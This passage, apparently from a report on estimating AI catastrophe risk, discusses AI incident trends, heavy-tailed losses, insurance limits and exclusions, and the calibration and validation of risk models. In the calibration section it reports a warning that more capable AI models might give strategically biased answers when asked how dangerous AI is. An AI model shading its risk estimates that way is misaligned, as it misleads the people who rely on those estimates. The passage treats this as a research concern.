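Perrier calls it a toy model and doesn't specify what c represents, though it might be computing power, a system's autonomy, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Nobody has measured the critical value c₀, the distribution of c, or the exponents m and p for any AI system. If researchers could identify c, they could reduce the risk by keeping it well below c₀, without knowing the shape of the tail.

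### Falling incident rates and rising losses

Insurers have some real losses to draw on, although none is close to a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether insurers can cover AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

That company's analysis of public data found that incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over two years, incidents rose fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of incident. The total number of incidents also kept rising, and the chance of a very large incident depends on that total rather than on the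 rate per use.

The worst losses seem to be growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues think some of these cases could settle for tens of millions.

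They see these cases as signs that the tail is getting heavier, because people now use AI for more consequential tasks. That is plausible, but larger record losses alone are weak evidence for it. If losses have a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1, quadrupling the number of incidents typically quadruples the largest loss, even if the tail has not changed.

### Limits and exclusions

A policy limit caps the insurer's payment but not the loss. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, points out that the policyholder bears any loss above the limit. The victims bear whatever part of that the policyholder cannot pay.

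Suppose that AI incidents cause losses of at least $1 million, with an alpha of 0.5 and a cap at $50 billion. The average loss is about $446 million. An insurer with a limit of $50 million pays the full limit on 14% of incidents, and its average payment is about $13 million, or 3% of the average loss. If the cap were $5 trillion, the average loss would be ten times as high but the insurer would pay no more, so the price of the policy carries almost no information about catastrophes.

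A limit of $50 million is realistic. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to that amount, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says nobody sells that much.

Insurers can also exclude AI losses from a policy altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The office is considering another exclusion for AI agents.

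Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Berkley that excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Courts may not enforce such broad wording, because they interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies by November 2026.

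The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policies covering it neither mention nor exclude AI. Another large broker, Marsh, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to look for other insurers if theirs does so.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company that supplies the AI model. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 10 and will almost never see more than 25. But if 250 of the policyholders use the same model, and their risk comes entirely from a defect that would affect all of them,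 the insurer still expects 10 claims on average but has a 1% chance of at least 250 in one year.

Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for AI catastrophes that cost more than about $50 billion. They propose other sources of money, including government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. A refusal to insure something is not evidence that it won't happen, since home insurers commonly exclude war and wars still happen.

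### Calibration and validation

All these methods depend on people judging probabilities, and the paper by Jackson and colleagues lists the calibration of such judgements among the field's unsolved problems. Few experts know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters may do as well as specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

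Some researchers have asked language models to make estimates in the role of experts. In cybersecurity, the models' estimates have been consistent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Comparing them with human estimates does not show whether they are accurate, because groups of human experts disagree with one another. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give strategically biased answers.

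AI risk models are even harder to validate. Insurers can check a flood model against recorded floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Even for cyberattacks, sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did and rarely note whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks without AI that they need to measure its effect.

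Researchers can test parts of a risk model with experiments. In one kind, novice hackers attempt a task with an AI system, and researchers measure how much it improves their results and compare that improvement with the figure in the model. This tests one step of a scenario, but not the later steps or how many people would die if every step succeeded.

Analysts can also build several models on different assumptions and compare the results. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but rank the same defence first, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Agreement is less reassuring if the models all omit the same thing, such as a scenario that none of the modellers thought of.

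Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest that errors in an input matter less if the result hardly depends on it. However, a cut-off can produce that stability artificially. In the invented example with an alpha of 0.5, truncating at 80 million deaths gives an average of 283,000 deaths per war. The analyst could multiply her estimate of the damage from larger wars by ten without changing that average, because her model excludes them. Varying the inputs therefore tests the tail only if she also varies the cut-off.
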